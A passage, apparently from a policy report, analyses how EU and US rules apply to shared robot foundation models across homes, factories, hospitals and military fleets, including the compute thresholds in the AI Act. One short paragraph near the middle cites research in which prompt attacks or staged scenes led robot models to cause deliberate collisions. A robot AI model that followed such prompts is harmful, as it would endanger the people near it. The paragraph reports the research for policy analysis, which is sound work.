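Foundation, the maker of Phantom, first pitched its robots for factories and warehouses. According to Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026), it turned towards defence during 2025, and at least two employees left over the change. In February 2026, eWeek's *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration* (2026) reported military contracts worth $18 million or more and talks about possibly arming the robots. By April, Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China* and other outlets were reporting a figure of $24 million.

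Focal News checked several of the company's claims against federal records and people who were present.

| Subject | Claim | What records or witnesses show |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon money | A $24 million contract | No such contract with Foundation. Its subsidiary Boardwalk Robotics holds four, worth $3.22 million in total. |
| Ukraine | Two robots sent in February 2026 for supply and reconnaissance tests | A journalist who travelled with the team said they never crossed the border. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology body, confirmed that no demonstrations took place. |
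| Loading mortar shells | Demonstrated with the Phantom MK-1 | The robot failed to finish the task in 15 minutes during a visit in July 2026. |

The documented contracts come to about 13% of the reported $24 million. The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son* describes the $24 million as research contracts and traces them to Boardwalk, which Foundation acquired. Boardwalk's research partner, the robotics institute IHMC, won its own award a year earlier, which may explain some of the difference.

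Many news reports repeat the company's claims, so the number of reports doesn't help in judging whether the claims are true. Semafor reported the contract and the Ukraine tests as fact in April. *Eric Trump's Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees* (Wilkins, 2026) still called the Ukraine trip a likely first combat deployment of humanoids three days after Focal News published the denials. Mike LeBlanc, a co-founder of the company, later wrote that he "didn't mean to suggest we'd actually delivered a demo".

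Foundation's plans to make robots in large numbers also look doubtful. Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026) reports that the founders aim to make 5,000 robots in 2027, but the only production order it describes was for parts for 100. LeBlanc's lawsuit, filed in December 2026, alleges that the company missed payroll and owes about $7 million to vendors and creditors. The company has in turn accused LeBlanc of misconduct.

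Scout AI, which Semafor names as another start-up working with the Pentagon, has built Fury, a VLA for defence based on an openly available model. The publisher of that model did not have to approve Fury or even know about it. More military versions of public models will probably follow, because the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 directs agencies to adapt the best commercial and open-source AI for their missions.

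The US Army has also tested what commercial humanoids could do for it. Its xTechHumanoid competition drew 103 entries, according to *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (Terrill, 2026). Ten finalists received $25,000 each. The finals took place on 10 September 2026, and the Army announced five winners, including IHMC, on 29 September. The tasks included checkpoint security, crossing gaps and firefighting. A robot could do most of these unarmed, so the weapons directive would not apply to it.

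Estimates of when humanoids will be useful in war differ widely. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said he wanted humanoid-like robots on the battlefield within six months (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine's former defense minister launches 'Manhattan Project' for killer robots*). Giuseppe Loianno, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Focal News that the technology was a decade or more behind the market's expectations. IHMC's Robert Griffin said the Army's individual requirements, such as running at 28 miles an hour with 50 pounds for 24 hours, were beyond the current state of the art.

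Griffin's example concerns the limits of motors and batteries, which a better model won't fix. Wheeled vehicles already have the speed, carrying capacity and range they need, so shared models may reach armies through vehicles like those in the example well before humanoids are ready.

### Company limits on military use

Some companies set their own limits. In October 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and Unitree, pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose mobile robots or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. The pledge allows sales to military customers, so a signatory could supply the example's unarmed vehicles as long as it did not help to arm them. The companies also promised to review customers' intended applications, but only "when possible", and a buyer can still mount a gun after the review.

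Licences can bind people who never signed a pledge. Meta's licence for its Llama language models bars military use, though in November 2024 Meta made an exception for US agencies and their contractors. OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that university researchers published in 2024, is built on a Llama model. Anyone who adapts OpenVLA for a foreign army could therefore breach Meta's licence.

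Such terms are hard to enforce. The developer of an open-weight model can't see who runs it, least of all on a military base. Even if the developer found out, it could generally recover only money damages under US copyright law when the infringer is the government or a contractor acting with its authorisation, so a court would be unlikely to halt use of the vehicles.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows what can happen when the developer has some control. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon decided in January 2026 that AI vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute was about Claude, a general-purpose model, but a recent version can do some robot tasks.

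Courts have split over the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. A federal district court blocked the measures in late March (*When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Business Law Today) and ruled in August that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic illegally (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The government had argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

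President Trump wrote a similar position into NSPM-11 in June, before the August and September rulings. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes the memorandum as seeking closer work with AI companies that comply with the Pentagon's demands. Crowell & Moring notes that it also bars vendors from disabling, degrading or materially modifying AI systems in military use. For a shared robot model, this ban affects ordinary safety work as well as disputes over ethics. If the developer in the example found a dangerous fault, it could send new weights to 22,200 civil machines overnight, but it would presumably need the US Army's agreement to change the other 100.

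A developer that wants to limit military use can block forbidden uses if it hosts the model, but the Pentagon regards that power as a risk and may buy elsewhere. If the developer hands over the weights, it keeps the customer but can rely only on a contract to limit use.

### Arming the example vehicle

Suppose an army workshop mounts a gun on one of the supply vehicles. At first, a soldier aims and fires it by remote control while the model only drives. Later, the army lets the model choose targets and fire. The table shows how the rules apply at each stage. The US directive applies only if the vehicle belongs to the US military, and the EU rules apply only if the vehicle is in the EU.

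| Rule | Unarmed | Soldier aims and fires | Model chooses targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Army's use excluded | Army's use excluded | Army's use excluded |
| Machinery Regulation | Excluded if the maker designed the vehicle for military use | No new duty | No new duty |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Does not apply | Applies, without senior review | Applies, with senior review unless an exemption or waiver covers it |
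| Legal review of weapons | Normally none | Required | Required again, because the weapon's function has changed |
| Export controls | Apply to an exported vehicle designed for military use | Apply to any exported vehicle | Apply to any exported vehicle, and probably to weights trained for targeting |
| 2022 pledge | Allows a signatory to supply it | Bars a signatory from helping | Bars a signatory from helping |

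Once the robot has a gun, the directive and the legal review apply, and both duties fall on the armed forces. The workshop hasn't changed the model's weights, so the model file's fingerprint stays the same and the developer can't use it to detect the gun. None of the rules in the table requires anyone to inform the developer. If the model ran on a hosted service, the developer might see the gun in the robot's camera images, but an army is unlikely to send those to a company's servers.

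Letting the model choose targets is a more dangerous change and harder to detect from outside. It might take only a new prompt and a software link to the trigger. An army that follows its own procedures would hold another review at this point, but a unit in a hurry could make the change in an afternoon. An inspector who examined the vehicle and the model's weights would find the same gun and the same model as before.

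### The arguments for and against excluding military uses

Governments have a good case for keeping weapons out of civil AI law. Conformity assessment checks whether a machine is safe for the people around it, which makes little sense for a machine designed to harm some of them. The law of armed conflict governs whom a weapon may target, and military lawyers know that law better than a machinery assessor would. Technical files and incident reports could also reveal weaknesses to an enemy. The EU has a constitutional reason as well, since its member states never gave it responsibility for national security.

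A commentary in Fortune (2026) appeals to democracy, asking whether the limits of national defence should be set by "elected officials accountable to voters, or tech executives accountable to their boards". The point has some force against a company that wants a veto over how an army uses its model. Syracuse Law Review's *When AI Ethics Collide with National Security* raises the opposing question of how far the executive branch may go in penalising developers whose safety policies conflict with military aims. In any case, the democratic argument gives a parliament no reason to exempt the army from rules that the parliament itself makes.

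Critics of the exclusion can point out that the rules that replace civil law are weaker than they sound. The US directive is a departmental policy that officials can waive or rewrite. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, says that NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to civil liberties while speeding up adoption. Legal reviews of weapons are usually secret. If an army found that the shared model failed to recognise people in wheelchairs, the AI Act would not require it to warn the hospitals that run the same weights.

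The exclusion in Article 2(3) is hardest to defend for unarmed machines. The law of armed conflict covers attacks in detail but has almost no rules for accidents such as a supply truck reversing over a mechanic. Military secrecy is also a weak reason to exempt a vehicle when a nearly identical civilian version works in a quarry. Combat vehicles may need exceptions, for example to keep moving after damage that would stop a civilian machine, but a government could grant these one by one. Article 2(3) does not stop a member state from applying civilian safety standards to its army's unarmed robots through national law or purchase contracts.

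## Checking where classification by use fails

Classification by use puts the example's four fleets under different rules although they all run the same weights. Kitchens and factories differ, so this is not a defect in itself. It becomes one if a danger spreads to another setting but warnings about it do not reach the people there, if a robot gets a new job and nobody reclassifies it, or if a provider can choose a lenient tier by describing its product carefully. All three can happen, but existing law addresses some much better than others.

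### One fault in many machines

A common-cause failure is one fault that makes many machines fail because they share a part, here the model. Suppose the example model causes one dangerous event per million operating hours in every setting. The home robots run 20 million hours a year and the factory arms 8 million, so homes would have about 20 events a year and factories about 8.

Those averages would be the same if every robot had its own unrelated model with the same failure rate, but sharing a model changes when the events happen and what causes them. Instead of separate events in homes every 18 days or so, each with its own cause, there would tend to be clusters, because whatever confuses one robot, such as a new style of glass door, confuses the rest. A bad update would be worse. The home fleet runs for about 55,000 hours a day, so a new fault that caused a dangerous event every 1,000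 hours would produce about 55 events in homes on the first day and another 22 in factories.

Use-based rules make a fault in the shared model hard to spot, because different authorities collect the reports from each setting. A factory inspector investigating a crushed hand would check the guards and the arm's speed, and would have no reason to ask about accidents in home kitchens. Similar events in two settings soon after both fleets received the same weights suggest a shared fault. An investigator can then give a copy of the model the factory robot's camera images and instruction. If the copy repeatedly produces the same bad command, the fault is probably in the weights, and every fleet running them has it.

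There is still little public accident data on robots with VLAs, so the best evidence comes from vehicles. In Phoenix in December 2023, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle. A few minutes later, a second Waymo taxi hit the same pickup. Both had wrongly predicted how it would move, and Waymo recalled the software in 444 vehicles. Two human drivers might have made the same mistake by coincidence, but two cars running the same software were likely to make it when they met the same pickup.

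Robots have had a comparable security problem. In September 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up software of several four-legged and humanoid Unitree robots. The robots had the same built-in encryption keys, so an attack on one worked on the others, and a compromised robot could attack others nearby. This was a demonstration rather than an accident, and the flaw was in ordinary code rather than a learned model, but it affected robots with different bodies and markets.

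The best reply is that recalls work, and shared software makes them faster. Waymo had finished updating its fleet before it announced the recall. However, one American agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), oversees the safety of all road vehicles, so a recall can cover every car that runs the software. No single agency oversees all the robots in the example. EU authorities exchange alerts about dangerous products, but the alerts identify a product by brand and type. Adding the weight file's fingerprint to every incident report would close much of this gap without new tiers.

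### How many hours it takes to show a low failure rate

If dangerous events happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. By this calculation, known as the rule of three, a tester needs about 3 million hours without a dangerous event to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million hours. The factory fleet runs 3 million hours in four and a half months.

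A model has to be much better than the target to pass this test reliably. If its true rate were exactly one event per million hours, it would have only a 5% chance of going 3 million hours without one. For a 95% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about one per 58 million hours. A test that allowed one event would take about 4.7 million hours, or seven months of factory work.

Machine-safety standards use similar figures to grade the parts of a control system that carry out a safety function, such as stopping an arm when someone opens a gate. According to IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, the grades are called performance levels, run from a to e, and depend on the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The table takes its failure rates from Certifico and adds how long the example's fleets would have to run without a failure to demonstrate each rate.

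| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Factory fleet | Home fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1.4 days | 13 hours |
| b | Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2 weeks | 5 days |
| c | Below 3 in a million | 1 million | 6.5 weeks | 18 days |
| d | Below 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.5 months | 8 weeks |
| e | Below 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3 years 9 months | 18 months |

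One failure per million hours is thus the boundary between levels c and d. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, the older industrial robot standards required level d for all safety-related control functions, and a design that keeps working after any single fault. The 2025 editions of ISO 10218 mostly assign a level to each function instead. They gained official EU status in September 2026, under the old Machinery Directive.

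These levels are not injury rates, because a failed light curtain leads to an injury only if someone walks through it while the arm is moving. The fair comparison is with a model that has taken over a protective job. If the example's developer relied on the VLA to keep an arm away from people, a factory could reasonably expect it to be as dependable as the light curtain it replaced.

Engineers can calculate a light curtain's failure rate from data on its relays and chips and from how well it detects its own faults, so its maker doesn't have to run it for 3 million hours. Nobody has equivalent data for the parts of a neural network. ISO's draft report on the subject does include a factor, β, for faults with a common cause that disable redundant channels together. But β applies to the channels within one control system, so a regulator can't use it to predict how many of 22,300 machines will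 fail in the same week.

### When factory hours count for homes

The factory fleet's 3 million hours count as evidence for homes only if the conditions match, and mostly they don't. Factories have trained adult workers, steady lighting and the same parts arriving all day, while homes have stairs, pets and children.

Good guards can also hide the model's mistakes. If the VLA swings an arm through empty space behind a fence, nobody is in danger, but the same command in a kitchen might break someone's nose. A well-guarded factory could log 3 million hours without a dangerous event using a model that would be unsafe at home. Recording every bad command and protective stop would help engineers find such faults, but would not by itself prove safety. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) rejects a similar shortcut for driverless cars, which is to base safety claims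 on extrapolations from how often human drivers take over.

There is a more careful way to carry evidence from one setting to another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a driverless car that has worked through a winter and now faces a summer in the same city. In their example, the assessor starts with these beliefs:

- There is an 80% chance that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios in winter, and the same for summer.
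- There is a 90% chance that summer is no worse than winter.

Many probability distributions fit those beliefs. The method searches them for the one that gives the lowest confidence that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, and reports that confidence. With 200 failure-free scenarios in summer and none in winter, it is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%. The 1,000 winter scenarios therefore replace roughly 120 summer ones, or about eight for one. Further winter driving adds less and less, because the assessor's starting beliefs limit how much winter driving can prove.

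That exchange rate comes from the example's numbers, so it shouldn't be applied to robots. The assumption that the new setting is probably no worse is more useful. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues support it by supposing that 9% of summer scenarios are adverse, compared with 14% in winter. An assessor would struggle to justify the same assumption for a robot moving from a factory to a home. Applying evidence from homes to factories looks easier to justify, because homes are more cluttered, but a factory arm can hit much harder.

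The method also assumes the system stays the same, and the researchers who developed it leave software updates to future work. This may be the bigger obstacle for robots. If the example's developer issued new weights every month, each version would run for about 670,000 hours in factories and 1.7 million in homes. Neither fleet would reach 3 million hours before the count had to start again. A regulator who wanted this kind of evidence would need either less frequent updates or a good argument that each new version was no worse than the last.

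### New uses for an unchanged model

A robot's legal tier depends on its declared purpose, but a new prompt can change its work without changing the model. Suppose a supervisor tells a factory arm to record how long each worker takes to hand over a part and to list the slowest three at the end of the shift. From December 2027, ranking workers this way will be a high-risk use under Annex III. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a third party that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk may take on the provider's duties. The supervisor's employer could then need a risk-management system and a technical file for a model it didn't build, because of a one-sentence prompt that its legal department never reviewed. A harder job takes more than a one-sentence prompt, but Skild AI's S1 can attempt one from a single video.

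A home can also be a workplace. A self-employed carpenter might have a humanoid do the laundry in the morning and hold boards at a bench saw in the garage after lunch. The carpenter is a private user of the robot for laundry but a deployer of it for carpentry. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the standard for industrial robots, excludes consumer products, and the service-robot standard was not written for feeding wood into a saw. If one home in fifty were also a workplace, 400 of the example's home robots would be used for both, twice the number in the hospital fleet.

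Resale creates a similar gap. EU product law applies mainly when a product first goes on the EU market, so a factory that sells its used robot arms to a school within the EU does not normally trigger a new assessment. The most important difference is that the people near the arms are now teenagers, even if the school changes only the prompts.

A mismatch between a robot's documents and its work suggests that its use has changed. The robot may have a tool that the instructions don't mention, be at an unexpected address, or receive prompts for tasks outside the declared list. Unless a provider hosts the model, the owner may be the only one with the logs, and requiring every household's prompts to be sent to a regulator would seriously invade people's privacy.

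Defenders of use-based rules can reply that this problem long predates AI. Carpenters buy household drills, and the law handles this by requiring manufacturers to plan for foreseeable misuse and placing duties on professional users. American car regulation shows that this approach can work. Tesla designed its Autosteer feature for attentive drivers on controlled-access highways, but some drivers used it elsewhere or stopped watching the road. NHTSA concluded that, despite Tesla's instructions to drivers, the system did too little to prevent this misuse, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to add warnings and checks.

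The same case also shows how slow the process can be. NHTSA opened its investigation in August 2021, and in April 2024 it opened another to find out whether the recall had fixed the problem. People could also misuse a robot with a VLA in many more ways. Nobody can lift a patient with a household drill, but a strong enough humanoid could try as soon as someone asked. Blocking untested prompts would reduce the possible misuses but make the robot somewhat less flexible.

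### Purposes that providers declare

Providers have a reason to describe their products narrowly in legal documents and broadly in advertisements, because a stricter regulatory tier costs them money. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, criticised the proposed Act for relying heavily on intended purpose. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, reported that some providers of general-purpose systems were already excluding high-risk uses in their policies to reduce their exposure to regulation.

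Classification by use would appear to be failing if a humanoid robot's terms of service excluded healthcare while its promotional film showed it helping an old man out of bed. A customer list full of care homes would be stronger evidence.

The Commission's draft counters this by treating high-risk uses of a broadly advertised system as intended unless the provider consistently excludes them, particularly where they are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable". The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents software companies, argues in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) that contract terms and acceptable-use policies should count, and that any customer who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use has changed its purpose and should be responsible. In September BSA went further, objecting in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon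 AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026) that no provider can technically rule out every foreseeable high-risk use, so the rule would classify systems by what they can do rather than by their intended purpose.

abeldantas, in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, defends the draft. The writer, who sits on the Commission's advisory forum for the Act, replies that a capable model is not automatically high-risk, because the provider can stay out of the tier by genuinely excluding those uses. Developers already train chatbots to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, so on this view they could fence off other uses too.

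Both sides read more into the draft than it contains. BSA describes providers as having to prevent every high-risk use, and abeldantas wants them to build real barriers, but the disputed paragraph concerns how a provider *presents* its system. It requires limits that are clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials. Careless marketing could put a robot in the high-risk tier, but a careful firm can still choose its tier. If it advertised its humanoid only for laundry and excluded patient care everywhere, it could probably stay out of the high-risk tier even if the robot could lift a patient. BSA's complaint about a capability test is therefore exaggerated.

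Technical barriers would be a better answer, but they are harder to build for robots than the chatbot comparison suggests. A chatbot can usually recognise a request for bomb-making instructions from the words alone, but a robot told to "lift the blanket" has to judge from its cameras whether doing so is harmless or might tip somebody out of bed. People also get round refusals. Perlo and colleagues describe research in which robots inherited the weaknesses of their language models, so that attackers could use prompts to make them cause deliberate collisions. They add that an attacker might also mislead a VLA with a specially arranged scene.

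Another reply is that the user's purpose should determine the classification. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a general-purpose system, rather than its provider, defines the intended purpose in the regulatory sense and may take on the provider's duties. This seems to conflict with the Act's definition, which refers to the use that the *provider* intends. It would also work badly in homes. A hospital could at least hire someone to write a technical file, but no regulator will demand one from a family that asked its robot to help a grandmother out of the bath.

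A disclaimer does less for physical safety than either side of the dispute implies. The European Commission draft notes that a provider has much less control over the half of the safety-component definition that concerns dangerous failures, because that half depends on evidence of the system's design and how it fails. BSA wants a contract statement to be enough to show that nobody should rely on a system for safety. Such a statement could settle what the provider intends, but it would not make a heavy arm less dangerous when the model fails.

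The declared purpose still matters under the Machinery Regulation, which brings in an outside assessor only if a self-evolving system ensures a safety function. A maker could declare that its VLA has no safety role while relying on it to steer around people. An inspector can test that claim by giving the VLA a command that would drive the robot into a dummy. If no other system stops the robot, the maker was relying on the VLA for safety.

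### The defence of use-based tiers

The physical harm a foundation model can cause depends on the robot it controls. The same bad command might make a toy arm tap a table and a factory arm break a wrist, depending also on whether the person nearby can get out of the way. The people who write robot standards therefore take hardware into account. Freda and Pera (2025), of the Italian workplace-insurance institute Inail, explain that the new ISO 10218-1 sorts industrial robots into two classes by the arm's maximum physical capability, ignoring any limits that safety functions impose. A new prompt can't move an arm from one class to the other, because the classes are based on the capability of the hardware, which the shared model does not determine.

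Defenders can add that robots have always shared parts. One company's motors may go into both dishwashers and surgical robots, and another's chips into many kinds of products, yet the law regulates the finished products. A defect in a shared part can cause failures in many products at once. Takata's defective airbag inflators went into cars from 19 manufacturers, and tens of millions were recalled in the United States alone, but no one proposed a separate risk tier for inflators.

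The comparison is useful but doesn't fully support the conclusion. A motor comes with a data sheet that gives its limits for load, temperature and working life, and a buyer can design around them. No developer can yet supply a comparable list of the situations in which a VLA fails. Under American vehicle law, if a defective part is in vehicles from several manufacturers, both the part's maker and each vehicle manufacturer must report the defect. The Takata case therefore supports both regulating finished products by use and requiring suppliers of shared parts to report defects.

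The most persuasive argument is that an independent safety controller can contain a faulty model. Suppose the VLA in each factory arm issues a dangerous command once every 1,000 hours, far more often than in the earlier calculation. Over 8 million hours of operation a year, the arms would issue 8,000 dangerous commands. Suppose also that a separate controller stops the arm when a person is too close. If the controller fails once per million hours, the boundary between levels c and d, and a technician checks it every 1,000 hours, a failure would go unnoticed for 500 hours on average. The controller would then be out of action 0.05% of the time and would let through about 4 of the 8,000 commands.

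To achieve the same result by improving the model, developers would have to make it 2,000 times more reliable, and nobody knows how to demonstrate that without years of operation. The controller is simpler, and engineers have long experience of assessing such devices, so a regulator with limited time would do well to examine the controller first.

This calculation holds only if the controller is independent and stopping is safe. Stopping may not be safe for a walking robot or a patient lift. Even a planned safety response can do harm if it depends on software that has misinterpreted the scene. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her and stopped. The taxi's software incorrectly assessed the collision and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles.

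Independent controllers largely address common-cause failure, because one bad update can't injure people everywhere if each robot has its own working protection. However, they don't pass warnings from factories to homes, and the home robots in the example may have only a force limit. Independent controllers also help when a robot's use changes, as long as the new job adds no new hazard, such as a knife in the gripper.

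The defence of classification by use is weakest on declared purpose. Harm may well depend on the setting, but under the AI Act the provider describes that setting and has a financial interest in how it is described. Regulators can compare the description with the advertising, the customers and the robot's behaviour in tests. For the home fleet, where the manufacturer assesses its own product, they could usually do this only after the robots were on sale.

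## Setting tiers by what the model can do

A provider can influence a use-based tier by how it describes its product. If the tier depended on what the model can do, the wording of its advertisements would matter much less, and the example model would stay in the same tier in homes, factories and hospitals. The AI Act already has a tier of this kind for general-purpose AI models. In practice, that tier depends mostly on how much computation went into training, because capability is much harder to measure.

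### The general-purpose test

Besides being general and competent at a wide range of tasks, a general-purpose AI model must be suitable for building into many different products. The Act's definition contains no numbers, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough test. A model passes if it meets both of these conditions:

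- Its training took more than 10²³ operations (single additions or multiplications).
- It can generate language, as text or speech, or it can turn text into images or video.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took ten times the threshold. A model that fails the test still counts as general-purpose if it is exceptionally versatile. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The text of 18 July 2025 appears to be current, since DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists Commission guidelines up to July 2026 and includes no revision.

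Training computation is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it from the size of the model and the amount of data, but the Commission concedes that it is an imperfect proxy for generality. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the threshold in the consultation version was 10²², a tenth of the final figure, with no condition on outputs. The Commission raised it after deciding that the smallest models in its sample, which academic groups and non-profits had trained for research, were not typical of commercial models. One of the eight models in the final sample, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, still falls below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10²².

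A higher tier covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The table summarises the duties at each tier, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes them.

| | General-purpose model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| How a model qualifies | The definition, with the 10²³ test as a guide | The Act presumes it above 10²⁵ operations, or the Commission designates the model |
| Paperwork | Technical documents for the authorities, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | The same, plus notice to the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it |
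| Safety | No specific duty | Evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |

Providers of models without systemic risk do not have to prepare the technical documents or the information for other firms if they release the model under a free and open-source licence. Many "open" models may not qualify. The robot model OpenVLA is built on Meta's Llama, whose licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. The guidelines treat that kind of limit as disqualifying.

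The duties have applied since August 2025, though providers of models already on the market have until August 2027. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission may demand access through a programming interface or to source code, and it has set out detailed arrangements for using independent experts. So far it has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

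Under the ordinary duties, a robot maker would learn what the model was trained on, what it accepts as input and where it performs badly, but the provider would not have to test the model on a robot. The systemic-risk duties would help more, because a provider that had to track serious incidents could connect a crushed hand in a factory with a broken nose in a kitchen.

The example model's robot training took 3 × 10²² operations, about one three-hundredth of that tier's 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission can designate a smaller model, but only if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Act defines systemic risk partly as harm "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". A fault in shared robot weights, such as failing to see a glass door, fits that description. But it falls outside the full definition, which covers only risks specific to the capabilities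 of the most advanced models.

### Whether a model that outputs movements qualifies

A model that outputs only movements fails the Commission's rough test, however much computation its training took. The Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and believes no other type of output gives such a wide range of abilities. It also lists a model trained to play video games as outside the definition. Such a model closely resembles a VLA, since both take in images and output control commands.

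However, the European Commission excludes the game-playing model partly because it does a narrow set of things, and a VLA that makes espresso, builds boxes and folds laundry on several kinds of robot is not narrow in that way. In an earlier set of answers, the Commission also accepted that a model with one type of output can be general enough if that type is flexible. Its examples are text, audio, images and video, but the wording does not exclude movement, which people use for nearly every physical job.

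Some VLAs could also meet the output condition directly. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 writes the next step of a job in words before it moves. GR00T 2 predicts what its cameras will see next, which might count as generating video if the developer exposes those predictions as images. A developer could avoid meeting this test of capability by removing the text output before release, even though the arm would be just as capable afterwards.

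It remains unclear whether robot models perform tasks "competently". π0.7 succeeds 60–80% of the time on unfamiliar tasks, which would be poor for a kitchen assistant but would have been remarkable for a robot two years ago. In *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*, the law firm Quinn Emanuel expects companies to litigate over which models are general enough, and robot models seem likely to be among those disputed.

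The Act's definition is better read as including a VLA used across homes, factories and hospitals, even if the model fails the Commission's test. But a developer whose model outputs only movements can reasonably treat the model as outside the rules for now, because the Commission has given the developer little reason to think otherwise.

### Working out the computation

The guidelines include a standard approximation for large language models, C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The formula probably overestimates C for a VLA with a separate action module, because the image tokens do not pass through every parameter, but it gives the right order of magnitude.

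For the example model, the calculation is 6 × 5 billion × 1 trillion = 3 × 10²². The other rows in the table change one thing at a time.

| Robot training | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Above 10²³? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example model | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10²² | No |
| Same recordings at 20 images a second instead of six | 5 billion | 3.2 trillion | 9.7 × 10²² | No, by 3% |
| Same data used four times | 5 billion | 4 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ | Yes |
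| Larger model | 50 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | Yes |

Data counts each time the model trains on it. In one of the Commission's examples, a model goes through 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. The second and third rows therefore involve no new recordings or tasks, yet one is just below the threshold and the other just above it. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so for the second row a developer could honestly report a figure on either side of the threshold.

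The 50-billion-parameter row is realistic. *Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence* (Koetsier, 2026) describes Natura-1, a 50-billion-parameter model from a little-known lab called Nature Will. It would cross the threshold if trained on about 330 billion tokens, a third of the example's data. But Natura-1 only controls robot hands, and on this measure it could still count as more capable than a smaller model that makes a robot walk, carry and lift.

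A developer could also train the 50-billion-parameter model and then distil it, which means training a smaller model to imitate it. The guidelines exclude the computation used to train the larger model, so a 5-billion-parameter version could stay under the threshold while keeping much of what the larger model learned.

### When the backbone counts

These figures exclude the backbone. Suppose training it took 10²⁴ operations, as the formula gives for 4 billion parameters and 42 trillion tokens. The backbone generates text, so it easily passes the general-purpose test. Training the whole VLA, including the backbone, would then have taken about 1.03 × 10²⁴ operations.

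The Commission treats fine-tuning as a modification of an existing model. Under the guidelines, another firm that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. In the example, that threshold is 3.3 × 10²³ operations, and the robot training uses only 3% of the original computation. The general-purpose duties may therefore fall entirely on the backbone developer, which has never built a robot. It would have to document the text and images it used, but these rules would not require anyone to document the trillion tokens of robot data.

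A larger backbone would not change the proportion. With ten times as many parameters and the same training data, the backbone would take 10²⁵ operations to train, which is the systemic-risk threshold. Robot training for the larger VLA would also take ten times as many operations, so it would still be 3% of the backbone's total. The Commission made the one-third mark relative so that the rule would treat firms that modify large models the same as firms that modify small ones.

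There is a good argument that the robot developer should be a provider anyway. The one-third mark is only a guide to whether a modification causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Training that enables a model to pour boiling water, when before it could only describe a kettle, looks like a significant change in capability, however little compute it used. But the Commission's FAQ describes new providers as exceptional and presents the one-third mark almost as a fixed rule, so a developer at 3% has little reason to expect a challenge.

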